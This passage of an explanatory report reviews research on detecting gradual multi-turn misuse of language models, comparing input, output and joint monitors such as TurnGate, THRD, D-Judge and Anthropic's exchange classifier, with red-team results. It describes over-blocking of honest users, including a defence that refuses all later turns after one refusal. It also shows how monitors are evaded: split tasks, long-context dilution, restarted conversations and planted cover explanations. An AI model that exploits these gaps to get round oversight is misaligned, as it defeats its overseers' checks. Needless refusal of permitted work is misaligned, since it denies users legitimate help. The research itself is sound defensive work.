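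The team ran those tests in early 2025, and the products have since improved. BELLS-O, the successor benchmark, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. On ordinary harmful requests, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% with a measured false positive rate of 0.0%. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The difference in detection was not statistically significant. Specialised systems were typically about five times faster. General models still did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, against 14.2% for the median general model.

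Both benchmarks test one message at a time, and Waibl and colleagues also excluded borderline content from their moderation tests. The benchmark results can help a service choose a fast first check, but recognising a dangerous question is a different task from recognising that seven ordinary questions belong to one plan. For the second task, the evidence from DecomposedHarm still favours a general model with good instructions over at least one leading guard model.

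### When honest users send the same requests

A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into one may ask for the same help in the same order. When they do, no input monitor can tell them apart, even by reviewing all their requests. If 99 consultants and one criminal send the same requests, the monitor has to stop all 100 users or none.

The requests also do not show how much the model has disclosed, which determines when a conversation reaches its closure turn. Shen and colleagues found that a sequential monitor running on GPT-5.2 missed 41% of harmful conversations and blocked 35% of harmless ones chosen to share technical vocabulary with them.

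A user's stated purpose is less reliable evidence than it first appears. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same information, and it answered one in full but refused the other because it sounded slightly more malicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on sets of prompts where the task stays the same and the apparent intent changes, found that minor paraphrases could also reverse a model's behaviour. Both studies tested models that answer requests, not input monitors, but a monitor has to work from the same words. Few honest people announce a harmful purpose, so such an announcement is strong evidence, much stronger than a harmless explanation, which anyone can type.

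OpenAI responded to this problem by training its models to consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, instead of whether the user was seeking help with wrongdoing. Training now rewards each answer according to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained each way, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained the new way gave safer answers to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and was about as safe on malicious ones. The study tested a change to the answering model, not a monitor, but the change addresses the same weakness. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse when the user clearly states a harmful purpose, so the request alone is enough to decide those cases.

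### Passing doubtful cases on

An input monitor can send a suspicious case to a monitor that also reads the answer, refer it to a person for review, or add a caution as the medical classifier did, rather than make the final decision itself. Sheoran and Hao recommend combining input classification with a review of the output and a way to refer uncertain cases. The consultant might then wait a few seconds longer but still get an answer.

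An input monitor could greatly reduce the traffic that a more expensive monitor has to read. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, an input monitor that performed as well as the one that read picture-story prompts would pass on about 97 harmful conversations and 18,200 harmless ones. The more expensive monitor would then read less than 2% of the traffic, and only the users in those conversations would wait for it. Human reviewers could not easily handle 18,000 cases, so they would need the second monitor to narrow them down. At a false positive rate of 35%, the input monitor would pass on about 350,000 harmless conversations, leaving the second monitor with much more to read. Everyday traffic should produce fewer false flags than Shen and colleagues' deliberately difficult examples.

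The second monitor checks only the conversations that the input monitor refers to it, so it cannot catch those the input monitor misses. If the input monitor fails to flag 41% of harmful conversations, the whole system can catch at most 59%, even if the second monitor is perfect. The operator can lower the input monitor's threshold and let the second monitor clear the extra false flags, but this takes more computation and delays more answers. If a harmful list of requests matches honest traffic word for word, a threshold low enough to flag it will also send the honest traffic to the second monitor.

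## How can a monitor notice harm spread over several harmless-looking answers?

A model contributes to a harmful project only through its answers, which is how ChatGPT helped the job fraudsters. The answers therefore contain what a user has gained, while a request suggests what the user wants. Users also control answers less directly than requests. They can easily word a request to sound innocent, but the answer still has to contain the material they need.

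### Scoring an unfinished answer

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor. As the answering model produces each token, the monitor estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, given the prompt and the answer so far. It stops the answer once k tokens have scored above a threshold. It scores each token while the model writes the next, so the user waits only about one token longer. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers it caught from about 99% to 91%.

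A simpler approach is to train a classifier on complete answers and then run it on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when run on the complete text, but 36.8% when run on unfinished text. The rate rose because the classifier had learned from complete answers, and each fragment it judged was another chance for a false alarm.

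Copying the whole answer's label onto each of its tokens would create a different problem, because a harmful answer can contain harmless text. One harmful answer in the paper first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then gives instructions after the word "However". If the opening were labeled "harmful", the monitor would learn to treat ordinary statements about the law as signs of harm.

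The researchers therefore built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every token. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. Only about a third of the words in harmful answers were labelled harmful. The method is crude, since a harmful sentence can contain harmless nouns, but two subtler methods gave worse labels when the researchers inspected them by hand.

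Token labels alone would not teach the monitor where an answer is heading. During training, a second scorer therefore judges the whole answer, and the training penalises contradictions between the two:

penalty = −log(1 − h + h × m)

Let h be the score for the whole answer and m the highest score for any token. If h is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to give a high score to at least one token in every harmful answer. The second scorer is needed only during training, so the deployed monitor omits it.

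The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. It stopped harmful answers after reading 18% of the text on average, and stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

The prompts probably explain some of that speed. The monitor is a joint one that reads both the prompt and the answer, and 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm respond to harmful prompts. When an answer to a harmful prompt does not open with a refusal, the monitor already has strong evidence that the answer is harmful. In gradual misuse, the prompt may look harmless and give the model no reason to refuse.

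### When every answer passes

The Streaming Content Monitor counts suspicious tokens within one answer. If a fraud is spread over four answers and none contains a suspicious token, the count is zero for each answer.

Giving a guard model the earlier conversation is not enough to catch this kind of harm. Shen and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the dialogue history, the new request and the proposed answer, and it still missed 99.8% of harmful dialogues. Qwen3Guard missed 78.8%, even with its "controversial" label counted as a block, and it blocked 13.7% of harmless dialogues. Summarising the conversation first did not help. Both models were trained to detect messages that break a policy, and these dialogues may not contain any. A monitor for gradual misuse has to judge whether the new answer, added to what the user already has, is enough to do the harm.

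### Blocking as a stopping problem

Shen and colleagues built TurnGate, a monitor that checks each drafted answer before the user sees it. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the new request and the draft, then either passes the draft or blocks it. A block replaces the draft with a refusal and ends the conversation. Like the Streaming Content Monitor, TurnGate is technically a joint monitor, but it differs from the request-only monitors mainly because it reads the answer before delivery.

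The closure turn t* is the first turn at which Suff(h, q, r, g) equals 1, or infinity if there is no such turn. Suff equals 1 if the conversation delivered so far (h), the new request (q) and the draft answer (r) would together allow a capable person to achieve the harmful goal (g), and 0 otherwise. TurnGate is not given g, so it has to infer the danger from the conversation.

Choosing when to block is then a stopping problem, in which each outcome has a reward or a cost:

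| Conversation | What the monitor does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never reaches closure | Never blocks | Reward for a completed conversation |
| Never reaches closure | Blocks at any turn | Cost of a false block |
| Reaches closure at t* | Blocks at t* | Reward for a timely block |
| Reaches closure at t* | Blocks later or never | Cost of a miss |
| Reaches closure at t* | Blocks at an earlier turn b | Cost of an early block × (1 − φ) |

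The term φ reduces the penalty for an early block that comes close to closure. In one version φ = b/t*, where b is the turn of the block and t* is the turn of closure, so blocking at turn 3 when closure is at turn 4 incurs a quarter of the full penalty. A stricter version squares the fraction, and the strictest applies the full penalty to every early block.

The penalty for blocking early accounts for the honest users who send the same opening requests, and whom the monitor would probably block too.

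### Identical requests with different closure turns

Suppose the job fraud requires a résumé, a reference, interview answers and an excuse for keeping the camera off. In each of three separate conversations, a user asks for all four in that order, using exactly the same words each time.

| Request | Conversation A | Conversation B | Conversation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Résumé | Complete résumé | Complete résumé | Complete résumé |
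| 2. Reference | Complete letter | Complete letter | Advice to contact a former manager |
| 3. Interview answers | Complete answers, plus a camera excuse | Complete answers | Complete answers |
| 4. Camera excuse | Another excuse | An excuse | An excuse |
| Closure turn | 3 | 4 | None |

In conversation A, the model offers the excuse one turn early, without being asked, because the interview will be on video. In conversation C, the model never writes the reference, so the user doesn't get everything the fraud requires.

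A monitor that reads only the requests must make the same decision in all three conversations. Suppose it earns 1 point for a timely block or for correctly letting a conversation finish, b/t* points for an early block, and 0 otherwise. It scores best by blocking at turn 3, which earns 1 point in A, 0.75 in B and 0 in C, for a total of 1.75 out of 3. A monitor that also reads the answers could earn all 3 points.

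This gap is narrower with real users, because they respond to what they receive. In conversation C, the fraudster would probably ask for the letter again, which would indicate to an input monitor that the first attempt had failed. Requests therefore carry some information about earlier answers, but none about the answer the service is about to deliver.

### Training and testing TurnGate

Shen and colleagues started with 400 harmful goals and 400 harmless ones that share their technical vocabulary, each set split equally between chemistry and cybersecurity. For each goal, an automated user held 20 conversations with GPT-5.2 and adapted its questions to the answers, producing 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. A language model that knew the harmful goal identified the closure turn, when the user had received enough. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rechecked the conversation at that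 turn and at the one before it.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trained in two stages. The researchers first showed it each turn with the correct decision, giving more weight to turns where an error would be more serious. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties based on the stopping problem. They tested it on dialogues from goals they had kept out of training.

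| Monitor | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, requests only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, requests and answers | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate after its first training stage | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 16.0% |
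| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of harmful dialogues in time, but half of those blocks came before closure. Its second training stage, reinforcement learning, cut the share of harmful dialogues it missed by about 20 percentage points. About 13 of those points became early blocks and only 7 became blocks at the right turn, so this stage mainly made TurnGate more likely to block harmful dialogues. The share of harmless dialogues blocked barely rose.

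The model trained on whole-dialogue labels missed fewer harmful dialogues than TurnGate did. It did so by blocking early in most of them, but it also blocked early in 39.1% of the harmless ones. Whole-dialogue labels don't teach a model which turn makes a conversation harmful.

With a false positive rate of 16.6%, TurnGate would still wrongly block about 166,000 conversations in the earlier example of a million. Everyday traffic should trigger it less often than these lookalike dialogues did. In one lookalike dialogue, a user studying the sociology of drug trafficking asked about community networks and border enforcement. TurnGate let all three answers through, while Qwen3Guard and the two GPT-5.2 monitors each blocked the conversation at some point.

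TurnGate was much less effective when an automated attacker could respond to a block by trying another approach. The attacker achieved 26% of its goals after one round of five attempts and just under 68% after five rounds. Against a monitor that inferred the user's intention without reading the proposed answer, it achieved about 77% after five rounds. Ending one conversation does little to stop someone who can start another, unless the service keeps a record of the first.

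### Moving to a new subject

The researchers also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other.

| Training subject | Test subject | Harmful dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |

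The loss looks severe for a service with many honest users, especially the tenfold rise in false blocks on chemistry, though Shen and colleagues call it moderate. TurnGate still beat the other monitors tested on the new subject by the paper's combined score, so some of what it learned carried over. It also reduced successful attacks in 10 of 12 categories from other benchmarks, but economic harm was one of the two that did not improve. A provider worried about job fraud would probably need to train it on dialogues about fraud.

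TurnGate also worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro, an answering model that was not used in its training. Its gains were smaller against a different kind of automated attacker.

### Did reading the answer make the difference?

Unlike the request-only monitor, TurnGate sees the answers, but the two also differ in their model, training and instructions, so TurnGate's better results could come from any of these differences. The cleanest test of whether answers help would be to train a version of TurnGate without access to them, which Shen and colleagues did not do.

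The untrained monitors allow a closer comparison, which does not clearly favour reading answers. With GPT-5.2, the request-only monitor scored 0.516 on a measure that combines timely detection with letting harmless conversations through, while the monitor that read both requests and answers scored 0.288. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger open-weight model in the tests, gave a similar result. The monitor that read both scored higher only with the small Qwen3-4B.

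The difference in instructions may explain this reversal. The request-only monitor had to judge what the user's requests could achieve together, while the other had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. In a split task the current exchange is usually acceptable, so GPT-5.2 may have judged it reasonably and still missed the harm spread across the conversation. Qwen3-4B improved greatly after training with essentially the same instructions and inputs, which suggests that the answers contain usable evidence but that a model needs training to recognize it.

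The paper's main example of success also doesn't depend on the model's answer. A user asks about security for cryptocurrency websites and, in the third turn, asks how to apply the information to a phishing site. TurnGate blocks at that turn, but the request states the harmful purpose openly, so a good input monitor could have blocked it before the model answered. The request-only monitor had blocked one turn earlier, when the user first mentioned phishing. A test with identical requests and different answers, like the three conversations above, would show more directly what monitoring the answers adds.

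### Problems with the closure label

The closure turn depends on a language model's judgement that the user has enough information. Requiring a second model to agree makes the label more consistent, but both models could make the same mistake. They might accept a plausible answer that would fail in practice, or miss a gap that an expert would notice. Shen and colleagues treat the labels as estimates and acknowledge that a different judge could choose a different turn.

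What the user already knows or has also affects when closure occurs. In conversation C, a fraudster who already had a forged reference would need only the other three items and would reach closure at turn 4. Someone who also had interview answers and an excuse would reach it at turn 1, with the résumé. The monitor cannot infer this from the conversation, so the definition assumes a capable person. That is a reasonable convention for building a dataset, but it may place closure too late for an expert or too early for a beginner.

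When collecting the dialogues, the researchers kept only harmful conversations that succeeded. The data therefore include no conversations like C, in which someone with a harmful goal never gets enough to achieve it. Those are the conversations where reading the answers should help most to avoid an unnecessary block. The researchers also cut each conversation off at closure, so the tests cannot show whether TurnGate would catch a user one turn late. A late block could still matter if the user came back for corrections or further help.

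Each test conversation also has a single purpose, whereas an ordinary user may move from a résumé to a recipe and back. Shen and colleagues list longer conversations with several purposes as future work. Pramod and colleagues' harm window addresses a related timing problem for agents, where harm may become achievable over a range of steps instead of at one turn.

### Carrying a judgement into the next turn

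*THRD* describes a defence that checks an answer after delivering it and uses the result to assess the next request. The user does not have to wait for the check, but the defence cannot withhold the answer it checks.

At each turn, one component rates the new request from 1 to 5. Another judges whether the conversation so far looks malicious, and a third judges whether the last answer might help with something harmful. The defence combines these into a risk score F:

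F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × E

R is the rating of the new request. E is the evidence carried over from the previous turn, which is zero if neither the history nor the answer raised concern. The multiplier gives this evidence full weight when the new request looks harmless and no weight when the request has the maximum rating. Three rising scores in a row add a further penalty. A score up to 2 leads to a normal answer, a score above 2 and up to 3.5 to a more cautious answer, and a higher score to a refusal.

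Suppose the last answer raised enough concern to set E at 2. A new request rated 1 would score 3, so the model would answer cautiously. A request rated 3 would score 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the model would refuse. Without the earlier evidence, the model would have answered the first request normally and the second cautiously.

In the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B, one type of automated attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with no defence and 1.59% of the time with the full defence. Removing the component that judges answers raised the second figure to 17.07%, while removing the component that judges the history raised it to 26.07%. The result for the answer component is better evidence for checking answers than the TurnGate study provides, because the rest of the system stayed the same. However, the test removed only a separate judgement about answers, and the other components may still have used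 information from answers in the conversation history.

Gradual misuse could also keep the answer check from running. To save computation, the defence checks an answer only when the request looks moderately risky, when a risky request follows a history that looks safe, or when the conversation is already well advanced. The résumé and reference requests might be too ordinary to trigger the check. If the model provides the last missing item before the check begins, the warning comes too late.

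Once the defence refuses a request, it refuses everything after it in that conversation. This makes sense against an attacker who would rephrase the request, but an honest user can't continue the conversation after one mistaken refusal. The paper's test of excessive refusals uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure this effect. The defence is also slow. On a single consumer graphics card, running all the components took about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with another. Most of that time was spent analysing the conversation history, while the answer check took less than 2 seconds.

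The defence gave much weaker protection in an outside test. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, ran four types of attack against three models, and the defence reduced the average success rate from 71.5% to 45.7%. The attack that succeeded at most 1.6% of the time against Llama-3-8B in the original paper succeeded 45.9% of the time in this test. The two papers used partly different harmful goals, and Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a gap this large makes the original figures hard to rely on.

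Their own method, RECAST, uses past requests and answers to estimate whether a conversation will become harmful within the next three turns. It gave advance warning of 88.3% of harmful conversations, an average of 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%, and added about 0.05 seconds per turn. Yet when the researchers used the warnings to stop live attacks, the attacks' average success rate was 45.9%, almost the same as with the older defence. Blocking on a forecast also means intervening before the user has enough to do harm, which the TurnGate objective penalises. RECAST may therefore be more useful for deciding which conversations to watch closely than for blocking them.

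### Changing the answer instead of blocking it

TurnGate can only pass an answer or end the conversation. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that advises the answering model before it writes. TrajSafe can give no advice, suggest a small safety addition, have the model ask about the user's purpose, redirect the content, or tell the model to refuse. The service can then act on weak evidence without cutting off an honest user. In the job example, the model could ask who is writing the reference before it drafts one.

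*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites answers to mislead automated attacks. Many of these attacks use a language model to score how close each answer comes to the harmful goal, then use the score to plan the next request. D-Judge rewords an answer so that it looks more harmful to the scoring model but keeps the same meaning. The attacker may then pursue an unproductive line of requests or stop early because the score wrongly indicates success. D-Judge changes outputs but flags nothing, so it is a defence rather than a monitor.

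A small language model rewrites the answer, and a separate check tests whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If the check fails, the system tries again, up to five times. Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter on pairs of answers with the same meaning but different harm scores from Llama Guard.

Five types of attack on GPT-4o succeeded 58.3% of the time on average without a defence and 8.6% with D-Judge. The best guard model tested reduced the average only to 40.4%. The researchers measured success on the original answers, so the misleading wording could not distort the result. D-Judge cut the success rate of the most resistant attack from 73.0% to 17.0%. The rate rose to 30.8% when the attacker continued after receiving a maximum score, so part of the benefit came from attackers stopping too soon.

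D-Judge keeps the meaning of the answers the same, so a person who reads them still gets all the information. The job fraudsters did not need a model to score their résumés, and rewording the résumés would not have stopped the scheme. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unlikely to work against attackers who do not rely on feedback from the defended system.

Honest users would receive the altered wording too. The rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and cautious phrases, which could make answers on sensitive subjects worse for the people who most need the caution. A version that makes answers sound milder avoids this, but it reduced the success rate of the most resistant attack only to 34.8%. On a general test of conversation quality, D-Judge lowered the average score from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, while accuracy at following instructions barely changed. Rewriting takes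 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 attempts in ordinary conversations, so a 300-token answer would take about 2.4 seconds longer. The service also could not show the rewrite until it had passed the check on its meaning.

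## Does judging requests and answers together catch more?

Separate input and output monitors can each pass their half of an exchange that is plainly harmful as a whole, because the meaning of an answer may depend on the request. Suppose a user tells a model that they have never had a job and asks for help with a reference. The request looks ordinary, since many honest applicants are in that position and a good answer might suggest asking a teacher. If the model instead writes a letter in which a former manager praises five years of work, the letter also looks ordinary unless it is read with the request, which shows that it is false.

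Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much judging the answer adds to judging the request alone. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and a language model labelled each exchange according to whether the answer complied with a malicious request. The prompts' original sources labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and only 18 prompts drew one from all seven.

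The researchers trained five classifiers on complete exchanges and tested each with and without the answer, choosing a separate threshold for each case.

| Classifier | Recall, request only | Share of flags correct | Recall, request and answer | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 61.0% | 46.5% | 75.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 66.7% | 45.9% | 75.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 7.1% | 87.6% | 74.9% |
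| WildGuard | 59.0% | 49.0% | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 61.4% | 47.8% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

After training, all five models performed better when given the answer as well as the request. Llama Guard's figures imply that its false positive rate fell from about 41% to about 1%. Before training, three of the five had gained little from the answer.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards joint monitoring, because a classifier trained only on requests might have done better at judging requests alone. The researchers also did not test any classifier on answers alone, so the gains could come from reading the answer rather than from reading it alongside the request.

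### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested joint monitoring against people who were paid to defeat it. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another that read the answer alone. The exchange classifier does both jobs. It first scores the prompt by itself. Then, as the model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far. It caches its computation on earlier text, so it does not have to reprocess the whole exchange for every batch.

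The researchers gave both the requests and the answers to their existing input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, rather than training a new model.

Testers looked for ways to get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

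| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those methods | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. The measured rate did fall by 53%, but the new rate rests on two failures. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally vulnerable, it would be expected to have 3.7 of the 15 failures. The chance of it having two or fewer is:

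P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

A gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore appear about a quarter of the time even if it were no better than the older system. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about a twentieth of the older system's rate to about twice that rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the failures as independent, and one tester may find several related methods. A later two-stage version, which also read both requests and answers, had five serious failures in 569,000 queries. Including those results lowers that one-in-four chance to about 8%, but the later test used newer classifiers and replaced four of the questions.

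The discovery times add some evidence that judging requests and answers together helps. Testers found methods that worked on all eight questions at similar rates, 5.8 per million queries with separate classifiers and 4.4 with the exchange classifier, but the one that beat the exchange classifier took far longer to find. That is a single case, timed by the tester who found it. The exchange classifier's other serious failure came much sooner, within 30 hours, which the paper gives as the longest any of its systems lasted before a first serious failure.

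The two systems also guarded different models, with the separate classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that how well such a system resists attack depends mainly on its classifiers.

A more serious problem is that the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku 3.5. The new system therefore used a larger model as well as adding context, so some or all of the improvement could come from the larger model. The larger model is also why the new system cost 50% more to run. The researchers did not test Haiku 3.5 on the answers alone, which would have shown how much the added context helped.

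Switching to the exchange classifier does not seem to have increased refusals for honest users. In its first week of live use, it refused 0.038% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers, though the two figures come from different traffic.

These results concern attempts to get forbidden answers. Gradual misuse may not involve any forbidden answers, so a monitor that judges requests and answers together also has to connect each exchange with earlier ones.

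### Detectors that read the whole conversation

A user's earlier messages can help a monitor even when it doesn't see the model's answers. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes a detector that reads the user's messages. When it read all the messages so far instead of only the latest one, its false positive rate fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.

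Some systems compress the conversation history to avoid reprocessing all of it at each turn. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the company Highflame that turns each user message into a list of numbers and uses it to update a running summary. It does not process the model's answers. The detector adds less than 20 milliseconds per turn. On 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, it had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two leading guard models.

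*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads both user messages and model answers. A standard language model compares every token with every other token, so a conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each requires about 38 million comparisons per layer. This detector first reads each message separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer, and produces a summary of each. A second stage compares the summaries and can look back at particular words in any message.

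On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models tested, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The researchers also tried replacing the detector's second stage with a simple average of the message summaries, which lets many ordinary messages outweigh a few revealing ones. That version caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%.

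This is strong evidence for comparing messages with each other, but weaker evidence about split tasks. Conversations in the training data counted as harmful only if at least one answer contained harmful content, which excludes tasks whose answers are all harmless on their own. Only about 4% of the harmful training conversations were split tasks. The detector also cuts each message to 256 tokens, less than a typical résumé, and keeps only the latest 24 messages. Hu and colleagues tested the detector without parts of its architecture, but not without one side of the conversation, so their results do not show how much the answers helped.

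*TRACE*, by Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), also uses both sides of the conversation. The answering model makes the assessment itself before it replies, so TRACE is not a monitor in the sense used here. The model reads the user's messages and its own earlier answers and lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or task splitting. It then makes the strongest case for an innocent reading of the conversation and for a harmful one, and scores how plausible each is. From these it produces a risk score between 1 and 5. At 1 or 2 it answers fully, at 3 it answers with caution, and at 4 or 5 it refuses.

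Seven kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded 74.9% of the time on average against the undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B. The best existing defence, STAIR, reduced this to 31.4%, and TRACE reduced it to 14.5%. TRACE also complied fully with 93.3% of sensitive but harmless prompts, while STAIR complied with only 53.1%. This may be partly because TRACE considers the innocent reading of a prompt. Each prompt was tested on its own, however, so the result doesn't show how TRACE treats an honest person in a long conversation about a sensitive subject.

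TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of attacks at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh. Early in an attack, there were few signs to find, even for a model trained to detect them. In ordinary conversations, TRACE found almost none at any turn.

The systems differ most in whether they can see the answer that the user is about to receive:

| System | User's messages | Earlier answers | New answer |
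|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the model writes it |
| TurnGate | Yes | Yes | Yes, before delivery |
| DeepContext | Yes | No | No |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| TRACE | Yes | Yes | No |

Hu and colleagues remove the last answer before their detector decides. Their detector and TRACE can therefore use past answers but must predict the next one. In the earlier example, where the camera excuse appeared unrequested in the model's third answer, neither system would receive the excuse until the user sent a fourth request.

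### When more text hides the evidence

As a conversation grows, the evidence of misuse can become a smaller share of what the monitor reads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful samples inside neutral filler text and tested guard models in 15 configurations. Average recall fell from 76% when the whole text was about 250 words long to 25% at about 32,000 words. In a smaller test with six guard models, which used real chat conversations as the surrounding text, recall fell from 69% to 27%.

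To test whether length itself caused the loss, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful sample. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by neutral text. In the six models they examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five as the neutral text grew.

Recall fell much more for some models than for others. WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a similar split in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. A provider therefore needs to test its own monitor on sessions as long as its users' sessions.

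How a monitor combines its evidence also affects what it catches. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many of these were probes, small classifiers that read the answering model's internal activations instead of its text. The probes covered only the input, which in some cases was close to a million tokens long. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks. One that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none, but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A third, which averaged scores within windows of ten tokens and used the highest average, missed 3.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

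Chen and colleagues found that guard models also did better when the text was divided. Their method cuts a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately, and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. When the surrounding text was chat, this raised the F1 score from 47% to 71%.

Cutting the text into pieces works when one passage is harmful by itself. It could make a monitor worse at catching a harmful task that has been split into parts, because those parts may end up in different pieces. Windows of ten tokens have the same limitation. A detector that summarises each message and then compares the summaries is better suited to gradual misuse, because it shortens the text without permanently separating the parts.

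More context also gives the user more influence over the monitor. A person who asks for a false reference can add that they are testing their company's hiring checks. A joint monitor receives this explanation and may clear the exchange because of it, while an output monitor receives only the reference. The explanation might be true, though, so a monitor that ignores it could flag an honest user. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how TRACE records its reasoning could try to manipulate that reasoning through the conversation. In research on monitoring agents, Pramod and colleagues cite a finding that monitors often do better when given less information.

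### Replacing separate monitors or adding to them

Anthropic replaced its two classifiers with one. Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier could also work alongside an output classifier, but they did not test the combination.

There is little reason to keep a separate input monitor if the joint monitor already scores each prompt before the answer begins. A second model mostly adds compute, unless it is small enough to use as a filter that selects which traffic the joint monitor scores.

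An output monitor has the advantage of reading a short answer alone, without the user's explanations or a long conversation to dilute it. In the *LongGuard* tests, guard models caught 83.5% of cases when the harmful sample was an answer that made up at least half of the text, but only 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 300-word answer at the end of a 32,000-word conversation is about 1% of the text.

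Adding a monitor also adds false flags, so a fair comparison has to hold the total number of false flags constant. Suppose a joint monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. To add an output monitor without refusing more honest users, the operator sets each monitor to flag only 0.05% of harmless conversations. The joint monitor now catches 75% of harmful conversations, and the output monitor catches 40%.

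| How the two monitors' catches overlap | Harmful conversations caught by the pair |
|---|---|
| The output monitor catches only cases that the joint monitor also catches | 75% |
| The two monitors' catches are independent | 85% |
| The output monitor catches every case that the joint monitor misses | 100% |

In the first case, the pair does worse than the joint monitor alone and costs more to run. Two classifiers trained on the same data to recognise the same forbidden content may be close to that case. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers, apparently because their errors were less alike.

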